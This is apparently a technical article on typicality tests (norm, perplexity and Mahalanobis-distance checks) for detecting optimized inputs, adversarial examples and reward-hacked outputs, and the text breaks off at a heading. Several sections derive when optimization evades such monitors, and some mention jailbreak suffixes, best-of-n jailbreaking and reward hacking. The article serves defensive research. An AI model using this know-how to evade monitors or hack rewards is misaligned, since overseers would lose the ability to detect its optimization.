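# Typicality tests as detectors of optimization against AI models

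## Typical sets and what optimization does to a sample

A typicality test checks statistically whether a piece of data could pass for an ordinary random draw from a known source. Researchers apply such tests to photographs, prompts, the random vectors from which image generators start, and the numbers inside neural networks. The tests rely on a result from information theory. When a random object has very many parts, almost all draws agree closely on certain averages that almost all conceivable objects do not share. Someone who searches for an input that makes an AI model fail, or for an answer that earns an undeserved score, is not drawing at random, so the result may differ from those averages by enough for a test to detect.

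### A biased coin

If a coin lands heads nine times in ten and you toss it 100 times, the most probable sequence is 100 heads in a row, with a probability of about 1 in 38,000. Any particular sequence with ten tails is about 3.5 billion times less probable. But there are 17 trillion such sequences, so exactly ten tails come up in 13% of experiments. A person who ran the experiment once a day would wait about a century, on average, to see 100 heads.

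Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, introduced the quantity that organizes this kind of counting. An outcome of probability $p$ has an information content of $-\log p$, which is large for rare outcomes and small for common ones. Entropy is the average information content:

$$H = -\sum_x p(x)\log p(x)$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and the biased coin has an entropy of 0.325 nats per toss.

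The log-probability of a whole sequence of independent tosses is a sum with one term per toss, so the law of large numbers applies to it. As $n$ grows, $-\frac{1}{n}\log p(x_1,\dots,x_n)$ settles toward $H$. Information theorists call this the asymptotic equipartition property, because the sequences that turn up in practice all have roughly the same probability, $e^{-nH}$, and so divide the total almost equally among themselves. The typical set collects them:

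$$A_\epsilon^{(n)} = \left\{(x_1,\dots,x_n) : \left|-\tfrac{1}{n}\log p(x_1,\dots,x_n) - H\right| \le \epsilon\right\}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a tolerance the user picks. For large enough $n$, the set holds more than $1-\epsilon$ of the total probability. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) turned this definition into a test for neural networks that generate images.

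The all-heads sequence has an information content of 0.105 nats per toss, well below the expected 0.325. At 100 tosses, the standard deviation of the average is 0.066 nats, so all-heads is 3.3 standard deviations out. At 10,000 tosses, the standard deviation is 0.0066 nats and all-heads is 33 standard deviations out. The typical set is also tiny. At 100 tosses, sequences with seven to thirteen tails account for 76% of draws but less than one hundred-trillionth of all possible sequences.

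The coin is an example of concentration of measure, the tendency of well-behaved functions of many random variables to stay very near their average. Language is harder to analyze because each word depends on the ones before it. *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) points out that the classical definition assumes a stationary and ergodic source (roughly, one whose statistics don't change over time and whose long-run averages are the same on every run), and that a language model with an end-of-text symbol violates this assumption.

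Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, proved a version that does without it. Before each token (a word or piece of a word), a language model has a probability distribution over what comes next, and that distribution has an entropy. The paper compares the average information content of a text's tokens with the average of these entropies along the same text. For long texts that the model itself generated, the two averages converge. A token's information content is its negative log-probability, so the first average is the logarithm of the text's perplexity. In every run they show with GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, the log-perplexity of self-generated text stayed within two standard deviations of the predicted value.

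### A thin shell in 16,384 dimensions

Image generators are a cleaner example because their designers know the exact reference distribution, the one that ordinary, unoptimized samples supposedly come from. A diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion v1.5 starts from a block of random numbers and removes noise from it step by step until a picture remains. The block measures 4 × 64 × 64, so it holds $d = 16{,}384$ numbers, each drawn independently from a standard Gaussian, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1.

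One draw from a standard bell curve usually lands near zero, but the length, or norm, of a vector of $d = 16{,}384$ such draws is usually close to 128. The density at distance $r$ from the origin is proportional to $e^{-r^2/2}$, which is highest at the center, while the amount of space at that distance grows like $r^{d-1}$. Their product gives the distribution of the norm, which peaks at $r = \sqrt{d-1} \approx 128$. The second derivative of its logarithm there is $-2$, which corresponds to a variance of 1/2 and a standard deviation of about 0.7.

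So the draws lie in a thin shell, a result called the Gaussian annulus theorem. Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Latent Geometry for Spherical Flow Matching in Image Generation*, give the exact mean norm, $\sqrt{2}\,\Gamma\!\left(\tfrac{d+1}{2}\right)/\Gamma\!\left(\tfrac{d}{2}\right) \approx \sqrt{d-\tfrac12}$, or 127.998 here. They also quote the bound that matters for testing, which is that the chance of a norm more than $t$ away from $\sqrt d$ is at most $2e^{-ct^2}$ for some constant $c$, whatever the dimension. *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026) puts the edges of the shell at three standard deviations, $\sqrt{d} \pm 3/\sqrt{2}$, which for Stable Diffusion gives norms from 125.9 to 130.1.

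This shell is the typical set. For a standard Gaussian vector $z$, the information content per coordinate is $\tfrac12\log 2\pi + \|z\|^2/2d$, and the entropy per coordinate is $\tfrac12\log 2\pi e$. They differ by $\tfrac12\left|\|z\|^2/d - 1\right|$, which is small exactly when the norm is close to $\sqrt d$.

How closely the norms of random vectors cluster around their mean depends mostly on dimension. Meral and colleagues report that the norm of a 16-dimensional Gaussian vector varies by 18% around its mean, and that of a 32-dimensional one by 13%. At 16,384 dimensions, the variation is about half a percent. They also measured the vectors that three image encoders produce from real photographs, taking 16 or 32 numbers at a time, and found that the norms vary by 16% to 23%. The encoders were not strictly required to produce Gaussian-looking output, so this concentration evidently occurs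 outside artificial noise too.

The all-zero vector has the highest density of any point in this space, $e^{8192}$ times that of a point on the shell. Yet random sampling will never produce it or anything close to it, since the chance of drawing a vector with norm below 64 is less than $10^{-2000}$.

A test therefore has to be two-sided. The traditional way to detect anomalies with a probability model is to flag only low-density samples, but this rule would treat the zero vector as the least anomalous sample. The same problem occurs in trained models. Nalisnick and colleagues describe a model of clothing images that gives an all-black image the highest density of any input tried, although it never generates one.

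In *Norm-guided latent space exploration for text-to-image generation*, Samuel, Ben-Ari and colleagues (2023) kept the direction of a Stable Diffusion noise vector fixed and changed only its norm. Picture quality fell when the norm was either above or below 128, as measured by a standard statistical distance between generated and real images and by how accurately a classifier recognized what the pictures showed. They attribute this to the model having been trained on hardly any norms other than 128.

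A sample can have the correct norm and still be atypical. The vector whose 16,384 entries all equal 1 has a norm of exactly 128, but random sampling will never produce it. *StressDream* (2026), which searches the noise of video simulators for robots and cars, found the norm insufficient and added checks on isotropy (no patterns across coordinates) and spectral whiteness (no structure in the frequencies). In practice, a typicality test consists of a chosen statistic and a limit on how far it may differ from its usual value in either direction, so passing the test shows only that the sample is typical on that statistic.

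### What a search does to a sample

Optimization pressure is any selection or search that makes high-scoring samples more likely than they are under the reference distribution. Best-of-n, which draws several samples and keeps the highest-scoring one, is a mild form. Gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts a sample in a direction that raises its score, can apply much more pressure.

KL divergence is the usual measure of how far a distribution has moved. It is the average of $\log\left(P(x)/Q(x)\right)$ over samples $x$ from the new distribution $P$, where $Q$ is the old one. If the coin's chance of heads falls from 0.9 to 0.8, the KL divergence is 0.044 nats per toss, or 4.4 nats over 100 tosses, and the expected number of tails in those 100 tosses doubles from 10 to 20. Developers often subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward during training to keep a model near where it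 started.

Whether optimization pushes a sample out of the typical set depends on the score. Suppose a coin that lands heads 90% of the time is tossed 100 times. If the score counts heads, the best sequence is all heads, which is far too probable to be typical. If the score instead rewards tails on every tenth toss and heads on the rest, the best sequence is typical because it has exactly ten tails, the most likely number.

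The optimization is hidden when the tester does not know the score being optimized. A tester who knew the score could work out roughly how optimized samples are distributed and compare that distribution with the reference distribution using a likelihood ratio. Without the score, the tester has only the reference distribution and needs an omnibus test, which is meant to detect departures of any kind. Nalisnick and colleagues set up their problem this way. Because an omnibus test is general, it is weaker at detecting any given departure than a test designed for it.

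### Four places to measure

The input is the most familiar place to look for optimization. An attacker adds a faint pattern to a photograph and adjusts the pattern until a classifier mislabels the image, or appends a string to a prompt and adjusts the string until a chatbot complies with a request it normally refuses. The tester can compare the image with ordinary images, or compute the prompt's perplexity, which tends to be high when the appended string is gibberish.

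A latent is the vector from which a generative model produces an output, such as the starting noise of a diffusion model. In *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization* (2024), Tang, Peng and colleagues used gradient ascent to increase the average brightness of pictures from Stable Diffusion v1.5. They optimized both the starting noise and the fresh noise that the sampler adds at later steps. With the prompt "black duck", 50 steps of ascent produced a white duck. They attribute this failure to noise vectors drifting into regions that random sampling almost never reaches, where the network's approximations are poor because it was trained only on ordinary noise. They distinguish this from cases where the reward function itself has a loophole. In those cases, pictures can score highly while remaining barely distinguishable from the model's usual output, so a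 typicality test could miss them.

Further in are the activations, the vectors that a network computes while it processes an input. Their coordinates have different scales and tend to move together, so the plain distance from the mean is misleading. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by rescaling with the covariance $\Sigma$, so that every direction has unit variance:

$$D^2(x) = (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)$$

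If the activations are Gaussian with $k$ coordinates, $D^2$ follows the chi-squared distribution with $k$ degrees of freedom. The p-value of an observation is then the probability that a draw from that distribution is at least as large as the observation's $D^2$. *A Distance-based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) applies this test to agents that learn by trial and error. It fits one Gaussian to the network's features for each action the agent can take, measures the distance from a new observation to the nearest Gaussian, and flags the observation if the distance exceeds a chosen chi-squared value.

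That rule sets only an upper limit on distance, so an activation vector exactly at the mean, with a distance of zero, would get the best possible score. Such a vector is atypical, like the all-zero noise vector, because ordinary draws have a $D^2$ near $k$. The p-value also depends on the Gaussian assumption, which real activations satisfy at best approximately.

The last case is a model's output. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model learns to write answers that score well with a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people prefer. This can lead to reward hacking, where the language model scores highly but fails to do what the reward's designers wanted. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses the answers a model wrote before RLHF as the reference distribution. It then computes the Mahalanobis distance of later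 answers from that distribution in the reward model's compressed representation of the text, for three language models on 15 datasets. GPT-4 labels which answers are hacked, so any agreement between distance and hacking is partly agreement with GPT-4.

It matters where typicality is tested, because samples that are close in one space can be far apart in another. *MIRA* (2025) makes this argument about diffusion models, where a very small change to the starting noise can produce quite a different image for the same prompt. A test of the noise alone may therefore pass a sample whose image is far from ordinary.

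### Error rates

Suppose a tester flags any Stable Diffusion noise whose norm is more than three standard deviations from the mean, outside the range 125.9 to 130.1. The false-positive rate, or the share of ordinary samples flagged, is then about 0.27%. The test's power, or the share of optimized samples flagged, depends on the optimizer. If a search raises the norms by three standard deviations on average and leaves their spread unchanged, half of the optimized samples exceed the upper limit, so the power is 50%.

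Many papers report neither number and instead give the AUROC, which is the probability that a random anomalous sample scores higher than a random ordinary one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance. The measure summarizes performance across all possible limits. In the example above, with distance from 128 as the score, the AUROC is 0.97, yet the test misses half the attacks at the limit its operator chose. When false alarms must be rare, the power at a stated false-positive rate is more useful than the AUROC.

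### Unusual for other reasons

Power and false-positive rates describe samples whose origin the experimenter already knows. An operator has only the flag and must infer its cause. The null hypothesis of a typicality test is that the sample came from the reference distribution, so rejecting it means only that the sample is probably out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning it came from some other distribution. Optimization is only one possible cause of this, so a flag alone does not show that a sample was optimized.

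A user who averages two ordinary noise vectors to blend two pictures produces a vector that any norm test will flag, even though nobody searched for it. Independent vectors in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the midpoint has a norm of about $128/\sqrt{2}$, or 90.5, which is 53 standard deviations too short. Samuel and colleagues show that blends along a straight line tend to come out as flat images or plain noise.

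Text can fall outside the typical set on either side. Mudireddy and colleagues computed the log-perplexity of several texts under Llama 3.1 8B. It was several standard deviations too high for an article from *Harper's Magazine* and a text from ChatGPT, and several standard deviations too low for excerpts from *Alice in Wonderland* and *The Great Gatsby*, which the model had memorized. Along the *Alice* excerpt, the model's next-token distributions had an average entropy of only 0.11 bits, and the actual words were even more probable than that entropy predicts. Llama would be very unlikely to produce the excerpt by sampling, because even if each correct token had a probability of 99%, a random continuation would depart from the original after about 100 tokens. A prompt optimized for high probability under the model would fall on the same side of the typical set as the memorized excerpts, and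 perplexity alone would not be enough to tell them apart.

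## Theory: how much optimization a typicality test can detect

Some optimization is too mild for any test to detect reliably in a single sample. Much stronger optimization can also go undetected if the test's statistic barely depends on what the optimizer changed. Both effects are easy to calculate in simple cases. The same mathematics that makes the typical set thin also implies that almost every ordinary input is close to one the model gets wrong, which helps the optimizer.

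### Choosing the best of a few

Suppose a test flags a share $a$ of ordinary samples, and someone uses best-of-n to choose which sample to submit. The submitted sample is one of the $n$ draws, so the test can flag it only if at least one of those draws was flaggable. The chance that none was is $(1-a)^n$, which puts a ceiling on the power:

$$\text{power} \le 1-(1-a)^n$$

With $a = 0.01$ and $n = 16$, the ceiling is 14.9%. This holds for any score and any test, so even a tester who knows the score cannot do better on a single sample. Best-of-16 is still a useful amount of selection, because if there are no ties, the chosen sample outscores a fresh ordinary one with probability 16/17, or 94%. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that best-of-n can achieve at most $n/(n+1)$ on this measure. They also mention that other researchers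 have used the method to jailbreak language models, making them answer requests they normally refuse.

The KL divergence of best-of-n follows from a short calculation. Replace each sample's score with its percentile $u$ among ordinary samples, written as a number between 0 and 1. For ordinary samples, $u$ is uniform. The largest of $n$ independent uniform numbers is below $u$ with probability $u^n$, so its density is $nu^{n-1}$. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density over best-of-n samples, for which $\log u$ averages $-1/n$:

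$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n + (n-1)\left(-\tfrac1n\right) = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For $n = 16$ this is 1.84 nats. Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is an upper bound, though many papers treat it as exact. If a model gives one of two equally likely answers, the true divergence cannot exceed $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, however many answers one draws. The formula is off by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, where $\delta$ is the probability of the most likely outcome. When no outcome has a probability above one in a million, the error is less than 0.0005 nats for $n = 16$. The formula is therefore safe to use for long texts and random noise, but not for one-word answers.

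| Draws ($n$) | KL divergence (nats) | Highest possible power at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 3.9% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 14.9% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 47.4% |
| 256 | 4.55 | 92.4% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | over 99.99% |

Once $n$ is far above $1/a$, the ceiling is so close to 100% that it no longer limits the test's power in practice. A thousand draws contain about ten flaggable samples, and the score determines whether one of them is selected. The power equals the ceiling if the score ranks flaggable samples above all others, but it stays at 1% for every $n$ if the score is independent of the test's statistic. For example, the length and direction of a Gaussian noise vector are independent. If someone picks the best of a million such vectors by a score that depends only on direction, the divergence is 12.8 nats, yet a norm test flags the selected vector no more often than a random draw.

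Most optimizers do more than pick from a list, but developers often hold them to a KL budget during reward training, and a budget also implies a ceiling. Reducing a sample to a yes-or-no verdict cannot increase the KL divergence. If the budget is $K$ and the power is $p$, then

$$p\log\frac{p}{a} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-a} \le K$$

At a false-positive rate of 1%, a test can have a power of at most 55% against an optimizer limited to a divergence of 1.84 nats. This bound is much looser than the 14.9% for best-of-16, because another optimizer with the same divergence could make the samples that the test flags more common. The bound reaches 100% at $\log(1/a)$, where $a$ is the false-positive rate. This is 4.6 nats here, and below it no test with a 1% false-positive rate can catch every optimized sample by testing samples individually.

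### Testing samples in batches

A tester who sees several samples from the same source can do far better. Call the reference distribution $P_0$ and the distribution of optimized samples $P_1$. The Chernoff–Stein lemma describes the best that any test can do with a batch of $m$ independent samples. If the false-positive rate stays fixed while the batch grows, the lowest achievable miss rate, which is one minus the power, shrinks roughly as

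$$e^{-m\,\mathrm{KL}(P_0\,\|\,P_1)}$$

*On Stein's Lemma in Hypotheses Testing in General Non-Asymptotic Case* (Burnashev, 2022) states the lemma using $\mathrm{KL}(P_0\|P_1)$, with the reference distribution first, the reverse of the order that measures optimization pressure. A test misses a batch when optimized samples happen to resemble ordinary ones, and this divergence is the exponential rate at which the probability of a miss falls as the batch grows. If the optimizer never produces something that ordinary samples often contain, the divergence is infinite. For sources with finitely many outcomes, *Asymptotically Optimal Tests for One- and Two-Sample Problems* (2026) proves that a suitable test then has a miss rate of exactly zero once the batch is large enough.

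The order of the arguments in the divergence makes a large difference for best-of-n. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a bound of $n - 1 - \log n$ on the divergence used in the lemma, which is 12.2 nats for $n = 16$. With the arguments reversed, the bound is 1.84 nats.

The smaller number, $\mathrm{KL}(P_1\|P_0)$, determines how soon a running monitor raises an alarm. *The Type-II Error of Test Supermartingales* (Forré, 2026) studies monitors that accumulate evidence by multiplication. The simplest one multiplies together the ratios $P_1(x)/P_0(x)$ for each sample so far and raises an alarm when the product exceeds $1/a$. The chance of a false alarm never exceeds $a$, however long the monitor runs. On optimized samples, the logarithm of the product grows by $\mathrm{KL}(P_1\|P_0)$ per sample on average, so an alarm takes about $\log(1/a)/\mathrm{KL}(P_1\|P_0)$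 samples. For best-of-16 at $a = 0.01$, this is about 2.5 samples.

If the tester knows the score, the power for a batch of fixed size has an exact formula. The best test multiplies the samples' percentiles and flags the batch if the product is too high. At a 1% false-positive rate, its power against best-of-16 is 14.9% with one sample, 69% with two, 97% with three and 99.9% with four.

The exponent is a poor guide to how a monitor will do on its first dozen samples, because these small batches are far from the limit that the lemma describes. At 12.2 nats, each additional sample should reduce the miss rate about 200,000-fold, but the fifth sample reduces it only 79-fold. Burnashev derives an upper bound on the miss rate that holds at any batch size, but in this example it guarantees nothing until the batch has more than 150 samples.

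A typicality tester doesn't know the score. *Asymptotically Optimal Tests for One- and Two-Sample Problems* analyzes a test that uses only the reference distribution. It counts how often each possible outcome occurs in the batch, computes the KL divergence of these frequencies from the reference, and flags the batch if the divergence exceeds a limit that shrinks as batches grow. The miss rate has the same exponent as if the tester had known $P_1$. But the bound on the miss rate also contains a factor of $(m+1)^k$, where $m$ is the batch size and $k$ is the number of possible outcomes. With 1,000 outcomes and a batch of 100, the factor is $101^{1000}$, which is too large for any realistic exponent to offset, and there are vastly more than 1,000 possible paragraphs or noise vectors.

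In practice the tester has to reduce each sample to a simple statistic, such as its norm or perplexity, before comparing a batch with the reference, and this can discard the evidence of optimization. For example, if samples are selected by a score that depends only on direction, their norms have the same distribution before and after selection. The divergence between the two distributions of norms is then zero, so a test on norms can't detect the selection however large the batch is.

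Samples in a batch may also depend on one another, as the words of a text do. *The Generalized Chernoff-Stein Lemma, Applications and Examples* (2025) extends the lemma to continuous and correlated data by replacing $m$ times the divergence of a single sample with the divergence of the whole sequence.

### Why the norm is a weak statistic

The norm test on diffusion noise looks sensitive because the typical shell is only about half a percent thick. To work out how much optimization it can detect, we can model optimization as adding a shift of length $s$ along a fixed direction $v$ to a standard Gaussian vector $z$ with $d$ coordinates. Beirami and colleagues recall that maximizing reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence gives the reference distribution reweighted by $e^{\text{reward}/\beta}$. When the reference is Gaussian and the reward increases linearly along $v$, the result is exactly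 a Gaussian shifted along $v$.

The squared norm after the shift is

$$\|z + sv\|^2 = \|z\|^2 + 2s\,(z\cdot v) + s^2$$

The middle term averages zero, so the squared norm rises by $s^2$ on average. Without a shift, the squared norm has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2d}$, which is 181 for Stable Diffusion's 16,384 coordinates. Raising the average by three standard deviations therefore requires $s^2 = 543$, so $s$ is about 23. The KL divergence between the shifted and unshifted distributions is $s^2/2$ in either direction, or about 270 nats for this shift. Even then, a test with its threshold at three standard deviations flags only about half of the shifted samples.

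A tester who knows $v$ can measure $z\cdot v$. For ordinary noise, this quantity follows a standard normal distribution, so a shift of $s = 3$, or 4.5 nats, moves its mean by three standard deviations. The norm test requires 60 times as much divergence for the same power, which means a shift of about 23 standard deviations. At $s = 3$ its flag rate rises only from 0.270% to about 0.275%, and at $s = 10$ the rate is still below 1%. Best-of-n could never reach a shift of 23, because finding a draw that far out along a given direction would take about $10^{120}$ attempts. An optimizer would need gradients or something similarly powerful.

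In general the norm test needs $s$ to be about twice $d^{1/4}$. As dimension grows, the shell gets thinner relative to its radius, which makes the norm look more informative than it is, because the smallest shift the test can detect gets larger.

When a shift in $d$-dimensional Gaussian noise has an unknown direction, no test can reliably detect every shift much shorter than $d^{1/4}$. This is a minimax result, meaning that a test's quality depends on the direction it handles worst. A test that rejects when the squared norm is too large already detects shifts of order $d^{1/4}$, so another omnibus test can improve on it by at most a constant factor. Ingster laid the foundations of this theory in a series of papers in 1993, and *Non-asymptotic minimax rates of testing in signal detection* (Baraud, 2002) gave results that hold for any fixed dimension.

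Baraud's lower bound, which has explicit constants, implies that with $d = 16{,}384$ and a false-positive rate of 0.27%, every test misses at least half the samples for some shift of length 12. The norm test detects half the samples at a length of 23, so no test can reduce that length by more than a factor of about two in the worst direction. A test that knows the shift's direction needs a length of only 3, and the large gap between 23 and 3 comes from not knowing the direction.

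A tester who knows something about the shift can close much of that gap. Baraud also treats shifts that affect only $k$ of the coordinates, when the tester doesn't know which ones. While $k$ is well below $\sqrt d$, the squared length needed for detection is of order $k\log d$. When an optimizer changes only one of the 16,384 numbers, a tester can check each number separately, with a limit strict enough to keep the overall false-positive rate at 0.27%. This test has a 50% chance of catching a shift of 5.2. Knowing that the shift is sparse no longer helps once it affects more than about $\sqrt d = 128$ of the numbers, and an optimizer that follows a gradient will usually change nearly all of them.

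Batches help too, especially if every sample has the same shift. *Minimax Euclidean Separation Rates for Testing Convex Hypotheses in R^d* (Blanchard, Carpentier and Gutzeit, 2017) gives the boundary for the average of $m$ samples as $d^{1/4}/\sqrt m$ when the direction is unknown, and $1/\sqrt m$ for a half-space, where in effect only one direction matters. Averaging 60 noise vectors would therefore let a norm test detect a common shift of 3. But an optimizer that works on a different prompt each time may shift each vector in a different direction, so that the shifts cancel in the average. Adding up the squared norms still works, but it takes about 3,600 samples to detect shifts of length 3.

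### Errors close to almost every point

Concentration of measure also helps the optimizer. In many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point is close to any region that holds a sizeable share of the probability. If a model makes mistakes on such a region, some small change to nearly any input will produce a mistake.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) give the cleanest demonstration in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, also known as *Adversarial Spheres*. They built an artificial task in which a classifier has to tell which of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, a random point lies on. In 500 dimensions, a network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million random test points. They then searched for errors by gradient ascent, moving the point back onto its original sphere after every step. From a random starting point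 on the inner sphere, the nearest error the search found was 0.18 away on average, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

Every point on the inner sphere has the same norm and probability density, so a test of either quantity cannot detect the errors this search found. Several defenses of the time relied on the assumption that adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to cause an error) lie away from the region where real data occur, but that is false for this dataset.

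Gilmer and colleagues also proved that any classifier with a nonzero error rate on this task has the same problem. Let $\mu$ be the share of the inner sphere that the classifier gets wrong, with $\mu$ at most one half. In $n$ dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt n}$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The proof relies on an isoperimetric inequality, a result about which shape of a given size has the fewest points near it. On a sphere, the errors are farthest from everything else when they form a single round cap. But almost all of a high-dimensional sphere's area lies close to its equator, so a cap that contains 1% of the area must extend nearly to the equator too, and most points are then close to its edge. The 60 networks they trained, with three architectures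 and various amounts of data, all came close to the theoretical limit.

The distances to errors are easier to compare with the norm test if we enlarge the sphere to a radius of $\sqrt n$, the radius of the shell of Gaussian noise. The $\sqrt n$ then cancels, so the distances don't depend on the dimension. If errors occupy 1% of the shell, the average point is within 2.3 units of one, and if they occupy a billionth of it, within 6 units. At 16,384 dimensions, the shell has a radius of 128, and a shift in a fixed direction must be 23 units long before the norm test has a 50% chance of flagging it. Movement along the shell doesn't change the norm.

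The theorem doesn't apply to a classifier that makes no errors on the spheres, and one of Gilmer's simpler networks did make none when given unlimited training data. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) removes this exception by counting a point as vulnerable if a small change moves it into a region that the classifier assigns to another class, whether or not the new label is wrong. It also uses a cube instead of spheres, where each coordinate is a pixel value between 0 and 1.

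Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. The rest of the cube is then large enough for an isoperimetric inequality to apply, and all but a tiny volume lies within a distance $\epsilon$ of it. If the density of the class never exceeds $U$, the share of the class inside that tiny volume is at most $U$ times the volume. The remaining members are either misclassified already or within $\epsilon$ of another label. Their share is at least

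$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}$$

The printed theorem has $2\pi\epsilon^2$ in the exponent, a misprint that later authors corrected from the proof. If a class is spread evenly over the cube, $U = 1$ and more than 99% of its members are within a distance of 1 of a point with another label. For comparison, the cube for a 224 × 224 color picture has a diagonal of 388.

In 2018, Mahloujifar and colleagues extended the error-based version to any imperfect classifier on any sufficiently concentrated distribution. These distributions include the uniform distribution on the cube and Lévy families, in which concentration tightens as dimension grows.

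### Whether real images concentrate this way

These theorems all assume that the data are spread out. Photographs of cats are a tiny fraction of all possible arrays of pixels, so their density could be enormous. In the formula above, $U$ may then grow exponentially with dimension and make the bound negative. Shafahi and colleagues recognized this problem and gave an example of an image class with no fundamental link between dimension and robustness. They concluded that the distribution of the data matters more than the number of dimensions. The book *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly treats the sphere theorem as a warning about geometry and probably not a complete explanation of practical adversarial examples.

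In June 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues examined this assumption directly in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*. They used pictures of vegetable seeds, pictures of food, and synthetic pictures that a classifier had to trace to one of ten image generators. They first estimated how much of the pixel cube each class occupies by fitting the smallest box that contains all its pictures and is aligned with their main directions of variation. The box's volume was roughly $e^{-\lambda n}$, where $n$ is the number of pixel values. For the seeds, $\lambda$ averaged 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels and 2.91 at 96 × 96. At the perturbation sizes that real attacks use, the bound of Shafahi and colleagues is informative only if $\lambda$ is less than about 0.0003.

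The exact values of $\lambda$ may be inaccurate. Each class had only a few hundred to a few thousand original pictures, which the researchers flipped, rotated and filtered to produce at least 30,000. Variants of the same picture probably fill less space than new pictures would. At the highest resolution, each picture has 27,648 pixel values, nearly as many as there were pictures, which tends to make some sides of the box artificially short. Still, $\lambda$ would have to be wrong by a factor of thousands to rescue the bound.

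So the theorems don't apply to these pictures, but the attacks still became easier as the dimension increased. The researchers trained 192 networks, with four architectures, four levels of defense and resolutions from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400, and measured the smallest change that made each network fail on 90% of the pictures it had classified correctly. From the lowest resolution to the highest, the mean squared change per pixel value for the most robust network at each resolution fell about 6-fold on the food pictures and more than 20-fold on the synthetic ones.

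These are changes per pixel value, and the larger pictures have 39 times as many pixel values. The total length of the perturbation therefore grew by a factor of about 2.6 for food and 1.3 for the synthetic pictures. It would have stayed constant if the data filled a cube evenly. Attacks become less visible at higher resolution, but more slowly than concentration alone would imply. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of neural networks.

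An attacker often wants a particular wrong answer, and the same study finds that this requires only a slightly longer perturbation than causing any error. It proves that, for data spread out over the cube, the added length depends only on how much of the cube the classifier assigns to the desired label. For a label with a thousandth of the cube, the added length is about 1.5 units in any dimension. In experiments on real pictures, where the theorem's assumptions fail, the gap between targeted and untargeted attacks also narrowed as resolution increased.

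The objection about real images doesn't apply when the reference distribution is Gaussian by design, as with the starting noise of a diffusion model. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro, 2026) gives an exact formula for a simple classifier on Gaussian inputs. The classifier computes a weighted sum of the coordinates and outputs its sign, while the true label depends on a second sum with different weights. An attack counts only if it leaves the second sum unchanged. If the inputs have $d$ dimensions and a typical length of 1, and the two sets of weights form an angle $\theta$, an attack of length $\epsilon$ exists for a share $2\Phi(\epsilon\sqrt d\,\sin\theta) - 1$ of inputs, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If the classifier is nearly perfect, with a correlation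 of 0.99 between the two sets of weights, an attacker who can change an input by 5% of its length succeeds on 9% of inputs in 256 dimensions and on 63% in 16,384.

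## Theory: optimization that such tests cannot detect

Larger batches don't help a norm test detect optimization when selection depends only on direction, and other statistics fail in similar ways. In some cases, evidence of optimization exists but finding it would take an infeasible amount of computation.

### Optimization inside the typical set

A test is consistent against an alternative distribution if its power approaches 100% as the batch grows. Nalisnick and colleagues proved that their typicality test is consistent against an alternative unless the alternative's typical set lies inside that of the reference distribution.

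To see why, call the reference distribution $P$ and the distribution of optimized samples $Q$. The test averages $-\log P(x)$ over the batch and compares the result with $H(P)$, the entropy of the reference. For samples from $Q$, the law of large numbers takes this average to

$$-\sum_x Q(x)\log P(x) = H(Q) + \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$$

The test will detect $Q$ with a large enough batch if the limit differs from $H(P)$. If the limit equals $H(P)$, batches from $Q$ satisfy the definition of $P$'s typical set, and the test passes them however large they are. This happens when $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = H(P) - H(Q)$, so an optimizer can move far from the reference undetected as long as its entropy falls by one nat for every nat of divergence.

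In the biased coin example with the score that rewards tails on every tenth toss and heads on the rest, the optimizer always submits the same 100-toss sequence, so $H(Q)$ is zero. The KL divergence is 32.5 nats, which equals the entropy of 100 ordinary tosses of the coin. The typicality test would pass a million copies of this sequence, although comparing any two of them would show that they were identical.

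Laine and Tomlin (2020), in *Testing for Typicality with Respect to an Ensemble of Learned Distributions*, proved an upper bound on the test's miss rate for a large batch of $m$ samples, with $\epsilon$ as the tolerance:

$$e^{-m\left(H(Q)+\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)-H(P)-3\epsilon\right)} + 3\epsilon$$

The exponent contains the same gap between the limit and $H(P)$. When the gap is zero, the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing.

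Nalisnick and colleagues use the subset condition to explain why a model trained on one collection of photographs, CIFAR-10, hardly reacts to another, CIFAR-100. But they describe CIFAR-10 as the subset, while their theorem requires CIFAR-100 to be the subset.

### Density depends on the coordinates

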